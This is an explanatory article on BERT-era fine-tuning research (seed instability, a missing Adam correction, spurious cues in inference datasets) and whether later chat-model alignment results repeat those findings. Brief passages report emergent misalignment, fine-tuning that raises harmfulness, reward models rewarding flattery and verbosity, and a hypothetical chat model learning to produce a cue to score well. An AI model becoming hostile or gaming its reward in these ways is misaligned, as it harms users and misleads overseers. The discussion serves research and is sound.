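# Fine-Tuning Findings from the BERT Era and Later Surprises in AI Alignment

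## What fine-tuning is, and how to tell a rediscovery from a resemblance

Fine-tuning means taking a pretrained model, a neural network that has already learned from a large body of general text, and training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. It became the usual way to build language software after October 2018, when Google researchers published a pretrained model called BERT. For about four years, researchers in natural language processing (the branch of computer science that deals with human language) studied how fine-tuning goes wrong. They found that results could depend on chance, that models picked up accidental cues, and that a model could lose abilities it had before.

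Since 2023, safety researchers working on much larger chat models have also reported surprising results. The best known is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it broadly harmful or hostile on unrelated topics. Some of these results look a lot like BERT-era findings, but it is harder to tell whether they are the same phenomenon. That depends a good deal on how researchers train and test the two kinds of model.

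### How BERT works

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the network an example, computes a number called the loss that measures how wrong the output is, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller.

Pretraining needs no human labels, because the answers come from the text itself. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) chose 15% of the word pieces in each passage, hid most of them, and trained the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one passage followed another in the source or had been picked at random from elsewhere. The training text contained about 3.3 billion words, mostly from English Wikipedia and the rest from books. The larger of the two models had 340 million weights.

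A model trained this way is good at filling gaps but not directly useful for much else. To turn it into a classifier, Devlin and colleagues put a special marker in front of every input. By the last layer, the larger network has turned that marker into a list of 1,024 numbers that summarizes the whole input. One new output layer multiplies the list by a table of weights, with a row for each possible label, and a standard formula turns the results into probabilities. A task with three labels therefore adds 3,072 weights, which start at random values, to the 340 million pretrained ones. Fine-tuning then adjusts all the weights, old and new. Each new task starts from the original pretrained model, so ten tasks produce ten separate models.

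One such task is natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If the premise is "A man is playing a violin outside the station" and the hypothesis is "Someone is making music", the right label is *entailment*, because the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. The hypothesis "The man is asleep" would be labeled *contradiction*, and "The man needs the money" would be *neutral*, since the premise leaves the matter open. Much of the evidence from the BERT era comes from this task. It is easy to score, but it turned out that models could easily choose the right label without working out how the two sentences are related.

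Devlin and colleagues tested BERT on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. The eight tasks they reported had between 2,500 and 392,000 labelled training examples each, and performance on each task was summarized by more or less one number. The bigger BERT model labelled 86.7% of the test pairs correctly on the largest task, a natural language inference set, and 70.1% on the smallest, also an inference task. Any of these results took at most an hour to reproduce on one of Google's AI processors, so other researchers could repeat the same run many times and see how much the results varied.

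### What a single score leaves out

The repeats matter because part of every run is chance. A generator of random-looking numbers sets the starting weights of the new layer and the order of the training examples. The number that starts the generator is called the random seed, and changing only the seed produces a different model. Devlin and colleagues had already noticed that their larger model was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran the training several times and kept the best result.

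The loss on the training examples shows whether a run has learned anything. In classification, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right label, averaged over the examples. It is zero when the model is certain of the right label and large when the model is confident in a wrong one. A model that gives each of two labels a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Some runs fail, ending no better than always guessing the most common label. In *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) found that the training loss in these runs stayed at about 0.69.

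Neither a low training loss nor a good test score is enough to show how good a model is, though. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (Du and Nguyen, 2023) gives a simple example in which one model answers only half of the test questions correctly and a second model answers only the other half correctly. Both score 50%, but they disagree on every question.

It also matters where the test questions come from. An in-distribution test draws them from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution test draws them from a different one. The largest inference set in GLUE includes a mild out-of-distribution test, because some of its test pairs come from kinds of writing missing from the training data. BERT scored 85.9% on those pairs, less than a point below its in-distribution result. This small gap did little to predict the results of harsher tests.

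### How chat models differ

A chat model is pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything before it, and it can write an answer of any length by repeating that prediction. After pretraining alone, it continues a text fluently but often doesn't do what the user wants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this in GPT-3, a pretrained model from OpenAI with up to 175 billion weights. Current training recipes still resemble theirs.

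The first step was supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate the answers token by token. This is the step closest to fine-tuning BERT, but it adds no new output layer. The model still predicts the next token, and one set of weights has to serve every task.

Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues used the rankings to train a reward model. They started with a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning and replaced its final layer, which picks the next token, with one that outputs a single score. If the answer people preferred scores *a* and the other scores *b*, the predicted probability that people would prefer the first is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, as in a BERT classifier with two labels. Like that classifier,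 a reward model is a pretrained network with a small new output, trained on labelled data, so it is a likely place for BERT-era findings to carry over if they apply anywhere in the making of a chat model.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, which had no counterpart in BERT fine-tuning. The chat model generated answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the supervised model kept the chat model from exploiting flaws in the scores. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples written by experts, while reinforcement learning updates it from its own output. The training data therefore changes as the model does, whereas a BERT classifier was trained on the same examples throughout.

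Developers have since added to the recipe. *WildTrace* (2026) lists direct preference optimisation alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation trains the chat model itself to give preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. Datasets have also grown. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes the training of two IBM models with 3 and 8 billion weights, which are small by present standards. Supervised fine-tuning alone used 4.4 million examples, about eleven times as many as the largest GLUE task. The models then went through five stages of reinforcement learning on roughly 169,000 prompts, followed by a short round of preference training.

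Judging the result is also different. Ouyang and colleagues estimated that classification and question answering, the main tasks in BERT-era testing, made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers did with its models. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%, and those tasks have no answer key. So they asked people which of several answers was better, and even their trained contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. They first had contractors rate whether an answer was potentially harmful, but that took too much guessing about how someone might use the answer, so they switched to narrower questions, such as whether the answer insulted a protected group.

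Loss was also a weak guide. The supervised models' loss on held-out examples stopped improving after one pass through the data, which normally means training should stop. Ouyang and colleagues still trained for sixteen passes, because people preferred the answers of models trained for longer.

Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. It changes the starting point of later experiments. Researchers who fine-tuned BERT usually started with a model straight from pretraining, whereas a finished chat model has already been through several rounds of training, and further fine-tuning can disturb the effects of each one.

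### Four questions

The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, described how a scientist's published finding can go unnoticed until someone else makes the same finding. In such a rediscovery, he wrote, "the signals provided by a discovery are lost in the noise". He did not think the repetition was necessarily a waste, since a result that several people find is more likely to be noticed.

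That account starts from findings already known to match. Deciding whether two findings match is a separate problem, and historians of science have long warned against seeing a forerunner wherever an old idea looks like a new one. Four questions help, and they apply equally to every pair of findings from the BERT era and after:

1. Is the effect the same?
2. Is the cause the same?
3. Would the earlier work have predicted the later result in advance?
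4. Did the later authors build on it?

To compare two effects, one has to describe the training data, the change in the model's output, and how researchers measured that change. Vague descriptions can make almost any two effects look alike. For instance, Ouyang and colleagues remark that training a reward model with 175 billion weights could be "unstable", and they used one with 6 billion instead. Researchers used the same word about BERT. The two problems may be the same, but the shared word alone isn't evidence that they are.

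Causes are harder to establish, and probably matter most. The best evidence comes from changing the supposed cause and checking whether the effect goes away. Association alone has misled researchers in this field. Mosbach and colleagues showed that two popular explanations for unstable fine-tuning, forgetting and small datasets, were associated with the instability but did not cause it. If the old and new problems share a cause, a remedy that worked on the old one has a fair chance of working on the new one.

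Hindsight most distorts judgments about prediction, because once a result is known, some older paper can nearly always be read as having foreseen it. A fairer test is whether a reader with the earlier papers and a description of the later experiment, but not its outcome, could have said which way the result would go and roughly when it would appear. This differs from asking whether an effect is predictable at all. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is predictable, but their predictions come from measurements on the model and its training data, which a reader of the BERT literature would not have had.

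Citations are only a first indication of whether a paper builds on earlier work. Authors can cite a paper in a long list without using it, or rely on an idea so familiar that nobody cites its source anymore. It is better evidence if they adopted the earlier experiments' controls or tested the earlier explanation against their own.

The answers lead to one of three outcomes. A rediscovery shows the same effect as an earlier finding, with the same cause, but doesn't build on it. An extension also has a known cause, but it either builds on the earlier result or shows an effect that goes beyond what anyone had reported, in a direction the earlier work gave reason to expect. A new finding has a different cause, or an effect that the earlier work gave no reason to expect. If nobody has established the cause, the case stays open.

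Suppose that in 2019 a team fine-tunes BERT to sort complaint letters into urgent and not urgent. Most of the urgent letters in the training data happen to mention Monday. The model marks any letter that mentions Monday as urgent, and the fault disappears when the team balances the data. Years later, a second team fine-tunes a chat model to answer complaints and notices that it offers refunds to people who mention Monday.

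If the example answers in the training data happened to offer refunds mostly to those people, balancing the data fixes the fault, and the second team didn't know about the first team's work, this is a rediscovery. The same thing went wrong in both cases, although the second model is bigger and writes a letter instead of choosing a label.

Now suppose the accident is in the human rankings, where the better answers happened to mention Monday. The reward model learns the cue, and reinforcement learning then teaches the chat model to mention Monday in its replies. This is an extension of the 2019 result, which explains the reward model's mistake but could not have shown a model producing the cue to score well, because a classifier produces no text. Anyone who understood both steps might still have predicted that behavior.

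In another version, the fine-tuning data contains no link between Mondays and refunds, and balancing it makes no difference. The team traces the fault to pretraining, where the model learned from many complaints about Mondays to treat the word as a sign of distress. The behaviour looks exactly the same as in the rediscovery case, but the different cause makes this a new finding. A team that trusted the resemblance would have spent its time on the wrong fix.

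Real cases are harder to classify, partly because the older models could not do many of the things that now cause alarm. A BERT classifier for natural language inference has three possible outputs. It can be wrong, but it cannot insult anyone, recommend something dangerous or express a wish to harm people. It also has no safety training for fine-tuning to undo. A 2020 paper that reports wide side effects from narrow fine-tuning may therore describe the same phenomenon as emergent misalignment, or one that only looks similar but has a different cause. The absence of hostile BERT classifiers does not settle the question either. Even if narrow training did push those models' weights towards something broadly bad, researchers could not have seen it from an output layer with three labels.

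## BERT training runs that failed by chance

BERT's developers dealt with unstable training by restarting it and keeping whichever model scored best on the development set, which is labelled data held back for choosing between models. This worked, but it left no record of how many attempts had failed.

A few weeks after BERT appeared, Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, plotted the scores of 20 restarts on each of several tasks. Some runs, which they called degenerate, scored close to random guessing. As a remedy, they tested fine-tuning BERT on a large labelled task before the small one. With 5,000 training examples, the extra stage cut the number of degenerate runs from five to one on a film-review task and from two to none on a sentence-similarity task. They worried that a model fine-tuned on little data might overfit or forget what it had learned in pretraining.

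Restarting also became a way to get higher scores. For their entry on the GLUE leaderboard, Phang and colleagues ran 100 restarts on each small task and submitted the best.

### Changing only the seed

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) measured how much the seed could affect results. They fine-tuned the larger BERT model 2,100 times across four GLUE tasks, changing only the seeds. One task was RTE, the small inference task, with about 2,500 training examples. In the others, the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), or whether a film review is positive (SST).

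Dodge and colleagues used one random seed for the starting weights of the output layer and another for the order of the training data. They tried every pairing of 25 weight seeds with 25 data-order seeds on the three smaller tasks, and of 15 with 15 on SST. The output layer has 2,048 weights, or 0.0006% of the model.

By changing random seeds, the researchers got a BERT run that scored 77.3% on RTE, compared with about 70% in earlier papers. On CoLA, which uses a correlation score where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, their best run reached 67.6, compared with 60.6 and 62.1 in earlier papers. On MRPC, their best run beat the published scores of three newer models, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Anyone comparing a lucky BERT run with an ordinary run of a newer model could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was better.

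Part of the gain was probably not real, though. The RTE development set has only 277 examples, so 7 points is about 19 answers, and Dodge and colleagues used the same examples to pick the best of 625 runs and to report its score. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*, later split the development data in half, chose models on one half and tested them on the other. After too many restarts, the expected test score started to fall, because the winning run was more likely to be one that happened to suit the half used to choose it. They recommended five or ten restarts.

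Neither the starting weights nor the data order was the dominant source of chance variation. On RTE, the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) was 6.9 points over all runs. It averaged 6.6 points among runs with the same starting weights and 6.7 among runs with the same data order.

Dodge and colleagues also argued that some seeds are better than others. One set of starting weights came first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last. Their statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, because they compared the best seed with the worst, and the extremes of any 25 seeds tend to differ. Only two of their eight differences would remain significant under a standard correction that divides the significance threshold by the number of possible pairs.

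On the three smaller tasks, much of the spread came from failed runs. These were usually easy to spot early, so Dodge and colleagues suggested starting many runs and dropping the weak ones. On MRPC, the best way to use the computing time for 20 full runs was to start 41, pause at 30% of training, and finish only the top 11. This method saved computing time but did not explain why runs failed.

### Forgetting and small datasets

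By 2020 researchers mostly blamed the failed runs on forgetting or a shortage of data. Forgetting seemed plausible partly because Mixout, a method that keeps resetting random weights to their pretrained values, appeared to make fine-tuning more stable. Mosbach and colleagues tested both explanations.

Mosbach and colleagues took three failed and three successful RTE runs and measured how well each model could still fill in missing words, BERT's original task. The failed models had become much worse at it. The researchers then replaced the fine-tuned layers with the original pretrained ones, starting from the top of the network. Restoring about 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the ability, so the damage was near the output. The successful models had also lost some of this ability in their top layers, but much less.

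The failed models hadn't learned RTE either. Their training loss stayed at about 0.69, the level expected from guessing. Catastrophic forgetting normally means that new learning overwrites old learning, but these models had learned almost nothing new. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the failed training had caused the forgetting.

To test the other explanation, they cut CoLA, MRPC and a larger question-answering task down to 1,000 examples each and fine-tuned BERT with 25 seeds. With the usual three epochs (passes through the data), many more runs failed than on the full datasets. But three epochs on a smaller dataset contain fewer training steps. When they trained for as many steps as on the full data, only one run failed, on CoLA.

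The clearest numbers come from SciTail, an inference dataset based on science questions. With all of its roughly 24,000 training examples and three epochs, BERT averaged 95.1% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. With 1,000 examples and three epochs, the average fell to 69.8% and the standard deviation rose to 17.9. With the same 1,000 examples and 71 epochs, which is about as many steps as three epochs on the full dataset, the average was 87.5% and the standard deviation fell to 0.9. More data improved accuracy, but extra steps were enough to make the model train reliably.

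### A missing correction

The failed runs all had vanishing gradients. A gradient measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The program computes gradients from the output layer backwards. In a failed run that Mosbach and colleagues examined closely, the gradients were large near the top of the network and almost zero further down. The lower layers therefore barely changed, while the top layers kept changing without the model learning the task. This also explains why the forgetting was in the top layers. In a successful run, the gradients were also small at first but started to grow after about 70 steps. RoBERTa and ALBERT, two close relatives of BERT, failed in the same way.

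Gradients vanished in the failed runs in large part because BERT's developers had left a correction out of their version of Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes in the weights.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. One, *m*, averages the gradient *g*, and the other, *v*, averages its square:

- new *m* = 0.9 × old *m* + 0.1 × *g*
- new *v* = 0.999 × old *v* + 0.001 × *g*²

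It then moves the weight by the learning rate times *m*/√*v*. Dividing by √*v* is meant to keep the size of the move from depending on how large the gradients are.

Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small early on, and by different amounts. After one step, *m* is 0.1 times the gradient and √*v* is about 0.032 times its size. Their ratio is about 3.2, when it should be 1. Standard Adam fixes this by multiplying the move at step *t* by √(1 − 0.999^*t*) / (1 − 0.9^*t*). BERT's version didn't, so its early moves were too large:

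| Step | Correction factor | How many times too large without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 1.3 |

The default training schedule gave some protection because it raised the learning rate gradually from zero over the first tenth of training, which kept the earliest updates small. On RTE, however, three epochs in batches of 16 examples come to only about 470 steps. The learning rate peaked at around step 47, when the uncorrected updates were still 4.6 times too large, and they were still 1.6 times too large at the last step.

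On GLUE's largest task, three epochs take tens of thousands of steps, and the error from the missing correction has almost disappeared for most of them. Small datasets looked like the cause of the failures because their training runs were short enough for the error to matter throughout.

Zhang and colleagues found the same fault independently and tested it by fine-tuning BERT with 50 seeds, with and without the correction. Without it, 48% of RTE runs scored below 55%, which is close to guessing. The correction made results vary much less between seeds on the four small datasets they used, but it made no difference on the largest GLUE task, as expected from the arithmetic.

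They also found that at least six open-source software libraries had adopted the altered Adam from BERT's original code. Phang and colleagues had used it, as had Dodge and colleagues, so their software caused part of the instability they measured.

### The recipe and its limits

Mosbach and colleagues proposed a simple recipe. It restores the correction, keeps the learning rate small and trains for 20 epochs instead of three, until the training loss is almost zero. They compared it with the default over 25 seeds:

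| Task | Default, average | Default, standard deviation | Recipe, average | Recipe, standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTE | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.3 | 2.7 |
| MRPC | 84.0 | 3.9 | 90.3 | 0.8 |
| CoLA | 45.6 | 25.6 | 62.1 | 1.8 |

The default's spread on RTE is misleadingly low. The default method averaged less than the 53% that always guessing the most common label would score, so most of its runs must have failed, and runs that fail in the same way get the same score. Mixout's spread on RTE was larger, at 7.9 points, but it was clearly the better method, with an average of 65.3%. On CoLA, the default had a spread of 25.6 because some runs went well and others failed.

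Mosbach and colleagues' recipe produced good results reliably, but not always the highest ones. Its best RTE run scored 71.1%, compared with 74.4% for Mixout, although its best CoLA run narrowly beat the best runs of both Mixout and the default. The long training didn't lower accuracy on the development set through overfitting, even when the training loss was as low as 0.00001.

Zhang and colleagues found another remedy that is hard to reconcile with the forgetting explanation. Before fine-tuning, they replaced the top one to six layers of the pretrained network with random weights. If losing pretrained knowledge caused the instability, this should have made it worse. Instead, with three epochs and the corrected Adam, the average RTE score rose from 69.5% to 72.6%, and the standard deviation fell from 2.5 to 1.6 points. The pretrained top layers may be so specialized in filling in missing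 words that they are a poor starting point for other tasks. Longer training gave much of the same benefit, and on CoLA, combining it with random top layers did slightly worse than the plain method.

Several older remedies looked less useful once Adam's bias correction was restored. Zhang and colleagues retested Mixout and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. Mixout helped inconsistently, and the penalty made no noticeable difference. Both had probably been compensating for the missing correction. Phang and colleagues' extra training stage still helped, raising the RTE average to 81.8%, but it needs a large additional dataset.

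Runs can still fail with the correction. Du and Nguyen used the corrected Adam but deliberately raised the learning rate, to 0.00005 for BERT and 0.00003 for RoBERTa, and between 9 and 13 of every 20 runs failed. More generally, these models can fail when early steps are too large, and leaving out the correction is one way to make them too large.

### Equal training loss, different models

The fix helped with runs that failed to learn, but it did less to reduce the differences between successful runs. Mosbach and colleagues compared 450 models fine-tuned on RTE with various seeds and settings, and found that models with almost the same training loss could have noticeably different accuracy on the development set. Because their training losses were already so close, more training couldn't be relied on to close the gap in accuracy.

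Some of that difference comes from the test itself, since two equally good models can score differently on a few hundred questions. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, worked out how to separate this noise from real differences in quality. Suppose a share *p* of runs get a particular question wrong, and mistakes on different questions are independent. The variance of the error rate (the square of its standard deviation) should then be the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all questions, divided by the square of the number of questions. Any variance beyond that reflects real differences between the models.

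Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Base and the larger BERT-Large 1,000 times each on MRPC. BERT-Base's test-set scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the real differences in quality came to only about 0.21 points. For BERT-Large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Choosing a lucky seed was therefore nearly useless for BERT-Base, where the top 15% of runs on the development set beat the average by just 0.09 points on the test set. A good seed did help BERT-Large, which partly vindicates Dodge and colleagues, who had used that model. Mosbach and colleagues had also seen no instability in BERT-Base.

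Jordan's figure for BERT-Large comes from fine-tuning that was still badly unstable, with test accuracy varying by more than 15 points, so it doesn't show how much variation remains once the instability is fixed. A rough estimate is possible using Jordan's approximation for two-label tasks, in which the variance due to test noise is about the error rate divided by twice the number of questions. With Mosbach and colleagues' recipe, BERT got 32.7% of 278 RTE questions wrong on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points from noise alone. The observed standard deviation was 2.7 points, and subtracting the variances would leave only about 1.2 points from real differences in quality. Jordan checked the approximation on image classifiers, so this is only a guide, but it suggests that the successful runs differed less in overall quality than in their scores.

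Runs with similar accuracy can still give different answers. When Du and Nguyen fine-tuned BERT on RTE with the corrected Adam, the standard deviation in accuracy was 1.8 points, but two runs disagreed on an average of 13.8% of the questions. Scores could also mislead about which method was more stable. On MRPC, Mixout had the smallest spread in scores of the five methods they compared, but the second-highest rate of disagreement.

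Differences between training runs can also grow when the test data differ from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers on photographs and estimated that their underlying accuracy varied by about 0.03 percentage points on familiar kinds of images and 0.26 points on sketches. McCoy, Min and Linzen had already found that 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT differed widely on unfamiliar kinds of test data.

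### Seeds in larger models

Outright failures appear to be rarer in newer models, although few researchers run enough seeds to be sure.

Pretraining itself seems fairly stable. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 pretraining runs of models that predict the next token, with ten seeds for each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million weights. Only two runs were abnormal, both of the largest model and both with sudden spikes in training loss. The experiments in *Straight to Zero* (2025) again suggest that the learning rate matters. Five pretraining runs of a model with 111 million weights ended with nearly the same loss, except when the learning rate was held constant at its highest setting, where spikes left some runs with a much higher loss. A spike partway through training differs from BERT's failure to start learning, but large steps seem to be a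 risk for both.

The part of the BERT problem that researchers didn't solve also appears in these models. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often models with different seeds gave the same answers to multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On two science tests, agreement was only about 0.5, even though the models' overall accuracy was similar.

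The clearest recent sign of failed fine-tuning runs comes from RoBERTa, a model from 2019. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) is about large language models but tests only RoBERTa. On one version of RTE, the model's accuracy over five seeds averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 18.2 points, which is about what three good runs and two failures would produce.

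Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found something similar in a much larger model. They trained a Qwen model with about 36 billion weights to reason in Greek, using LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of added ones. For weeks they had compared datasets and training schedules by running each once. When they repeated one setup with three seeds, they got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than every difference they had been trying to explain, and they had to withdraw five conclusions.

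The low score looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos read it the same way. In that run, the model left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. Its logic score fell to 35.6, close to the score of about 33 it would get by giving the same answer to every question. But it had learned to reason in Greek as consistently as in the other runs, so this was at most a partial failure. A BERT-style classifier has only one task, so it has no real equivalent of a partial failure like this.

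It is still unclear whether the cause is the same. The experiment varied the seed but not the learning rate or the number of steps, and adjusting those is what fixed BERT. Kirouane and Petrocheilos present their result as a replication of earlier work on training variance, so they were not unknowingly rediscovering an old finding.

Smaller differences can mislead as well. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a competition entry based on a model with 7 billion weights seemed to improve steadily with more training data, and one of the steps was statistically significant. With three new seeds, the trend vanished and the best amount of data was different for each seed. The significance test had allowed for the choice of test questions but not for the choice of seed. Some results do hold up across seeds. *PriFT* (2026) describes a new fine-tuning method that beat the best alternative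 by 3.25 points on one measure of mathematical ability and 6.49 on another, averaged over three seeds. The variation between runs was small compared with those gains.

Three seeds are enough to check a large average improvement, but too few to rule out rare failures. If 10% of runs fail, there is a 73% chance that three runs will all succeed. Even after five successes, the failure rate could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. With 25 successes, as many runs as Mosbach and colleagues used for each setting, that upper limit falls to about 11%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect reliably and about 40 to detect one half that size, which was more than they could run.

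Seeds also affect measurements of safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports results from fine-tuning each model five times with different seeds and scoring how harmful its answers were. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion weights could score 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness after the same training on the same data.

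## Models that learn accidental cues in their training data

A fine-tuned model can do well on every usual measure and still have learned the wrong thing. It can lower its training loss by using anything in the input that helps predict the label, even if it is unrelated to the task. A spurious cue is a feature that appears with the right answer in the training data but doesn't make it right, like the word "Monday" in the invented complaint-letter example. An in-distribution test rarely exposes the problem because it contains the same cues.

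### Predicting the label from half the pair

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the big inference datasets. For SNLI, one of these datasets, each worker read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested whether the workers' habits revealed the labels. They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the caption, the classifier couldn't tell whether a hypothesis followed from it, so it should have done about as well as always guessing the most common label, which scores 34.3%, but it scored 67.0%. On MultiNLI, the large inference set in GLUE, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for guessing the most common label.

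Contradictions often contained "nobody", "no" or "never", presumably because the quickest way to contradict a caption is to negate it. "Sleeping" was another sign of contradiction, since it rules out almost any activity in a photo. Neutral hypotheses tended to be long, with a median of nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Some patterns may have come from the instructions. Their example paired a caption about two dogs running through a field with the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailment.

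Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test questions into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. They tested three strong models from before BERT, all of which took both the premise and the hypothesis as input. The best scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that a good part of its overall score came from cues in the hypothesis, though the hard questions may also have been harder in other ways. A model that used only those cues would have scored far below 72.7% on the hard questions.

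### BERT and argument comprehension

A year later, BERT seemed nearly as good as people at a task in judging arguments. Each question gives a reason and a claim, and the model has to choose which of two unstated assumptions, called warrants, connects them. In one example, the reason is "People can choose not to use Google" and the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly". The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. Choosing between them seems to require some knowledge of search engines and monopolies.

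BERT's best run scored 77.0%, and people without training averaged 79.8%. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this hard to believe, since BERT had only 1,210 training examples and nobody had given it the background knowledge. (Five of their 20 runs also failed outright, in the way that Devlin and colleagues had described.)

Niven and Kao found that the word "not" was a useful cue. In 64% of the questions it appeared in only one of the two warrants, and in those questions the warrant with "not" was right 61% of the time. But this cue can't explain BERT's whole score. A rule that always picked the warrant with "not", and guessed on the other questions, would score about 57% on the whole dataset and only 52% on the test questions. BERT must have combined many weaker cues. When they showed it only the two warrants, its best run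 still scored 71.2%.

They argued that similar cues in the reasons and claims accounted for the remaining six points. That estimate is rather loose because it adds up differences between the best of many runs. Their second experiment is more convincing. For every test question, they added a mirror image in which the claim was negated and the other warrant was correct. In one mirror image, the claim "Google is a harmful monopoly" goes with the warrant that all other search engines redirect to Google. This made every word in the warrants appear equally often in right and wrong answers, so the warrants alone contained no useful cue. BERT's best run fell to 53.3%, and its average was 50.4%.

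The task's creators had come close to this result. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) reports that models did no better than guessing after mirrored examples were added to the training data only. Yet it concludes that looking at words and phrases is not enough to solve the task.

BERT also depended less on "not" than the weaker models did, at least on the questions that were easy for it. It had apparently learned when to ignore that word and use subtler patterns. A stronger model's reliance on accidental cues may therefore be harder to detect, because checking for the most obvious cue will miss the others.

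### HANS and the failure of word overlap

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, started from shortcuts that a model might plausibly learn and wrote questions on which each shortcut gives the wrong answer. Their test set, HANS, targets three heuristics, or rules of thumb:

| Heuristic | What it assumes | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" |
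| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" |

In the first example, every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, so the overlap rule predicts *entailment*. But the actor paid the doctor, and nothing in the premise suggests that the doctor paid anyone. The rule would also predict *entailment* for "The actor paid the doctor", this time correctly. A test made up of pairs like the second can't distinguish a model that understands the sentence from one that matches words.

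The overlap rule is usually right where it applies in MultiNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that supported it and 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contained a negation and the hypothesis did not, so a model could handle those examples by learning one more shortcut instead of using word order.

BERT scored 84.1% on MultiNLI. On HANS, it was nearly always right when the heuristics gave the correct answer. When they gave the wrong one, its accuracy was well below the 50% expected from guessing, though other seeds later gave very different results. It scored 0% on questions that swapped subject and object. Three linguists averaged 97%, so the questions were answerable. Crowd workers averaged only 76%, but they did about equally well whether the heuristics gave the right or wrong answer, so their mistakes probably had a different cause.

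McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-style examples to the training data, making it about 8% larger. BERT now did very well on HANS and no worse on MultiNLI, which supports their view that its earlier failures came mostly from the training data rather than the design of the network. But BERT didn't always generalize to sentence types missing from the added examples. When they left out passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis, BERT scored 0% on them. This is probably because the added data still contained many passive sentences that don't entail it, and BERT seems to have learned a new shortcut from those.

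### Length and formatting in reward models

Reward models also learn accidental cues, as one would expect from their close resemblance to BERT classifiers. The best-known cue is response length, which researchers have studied since at least *A Long Way to Go* (2023).

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured the effects of length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite 100 answers to increase it, then rewrite the results to reverse the change. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would be in both. Three people judged each pair.

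The tested models, which included four reward models, chose the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. The stronger preference for lists is mostly harmless because people also liked the lists. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, but on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon.

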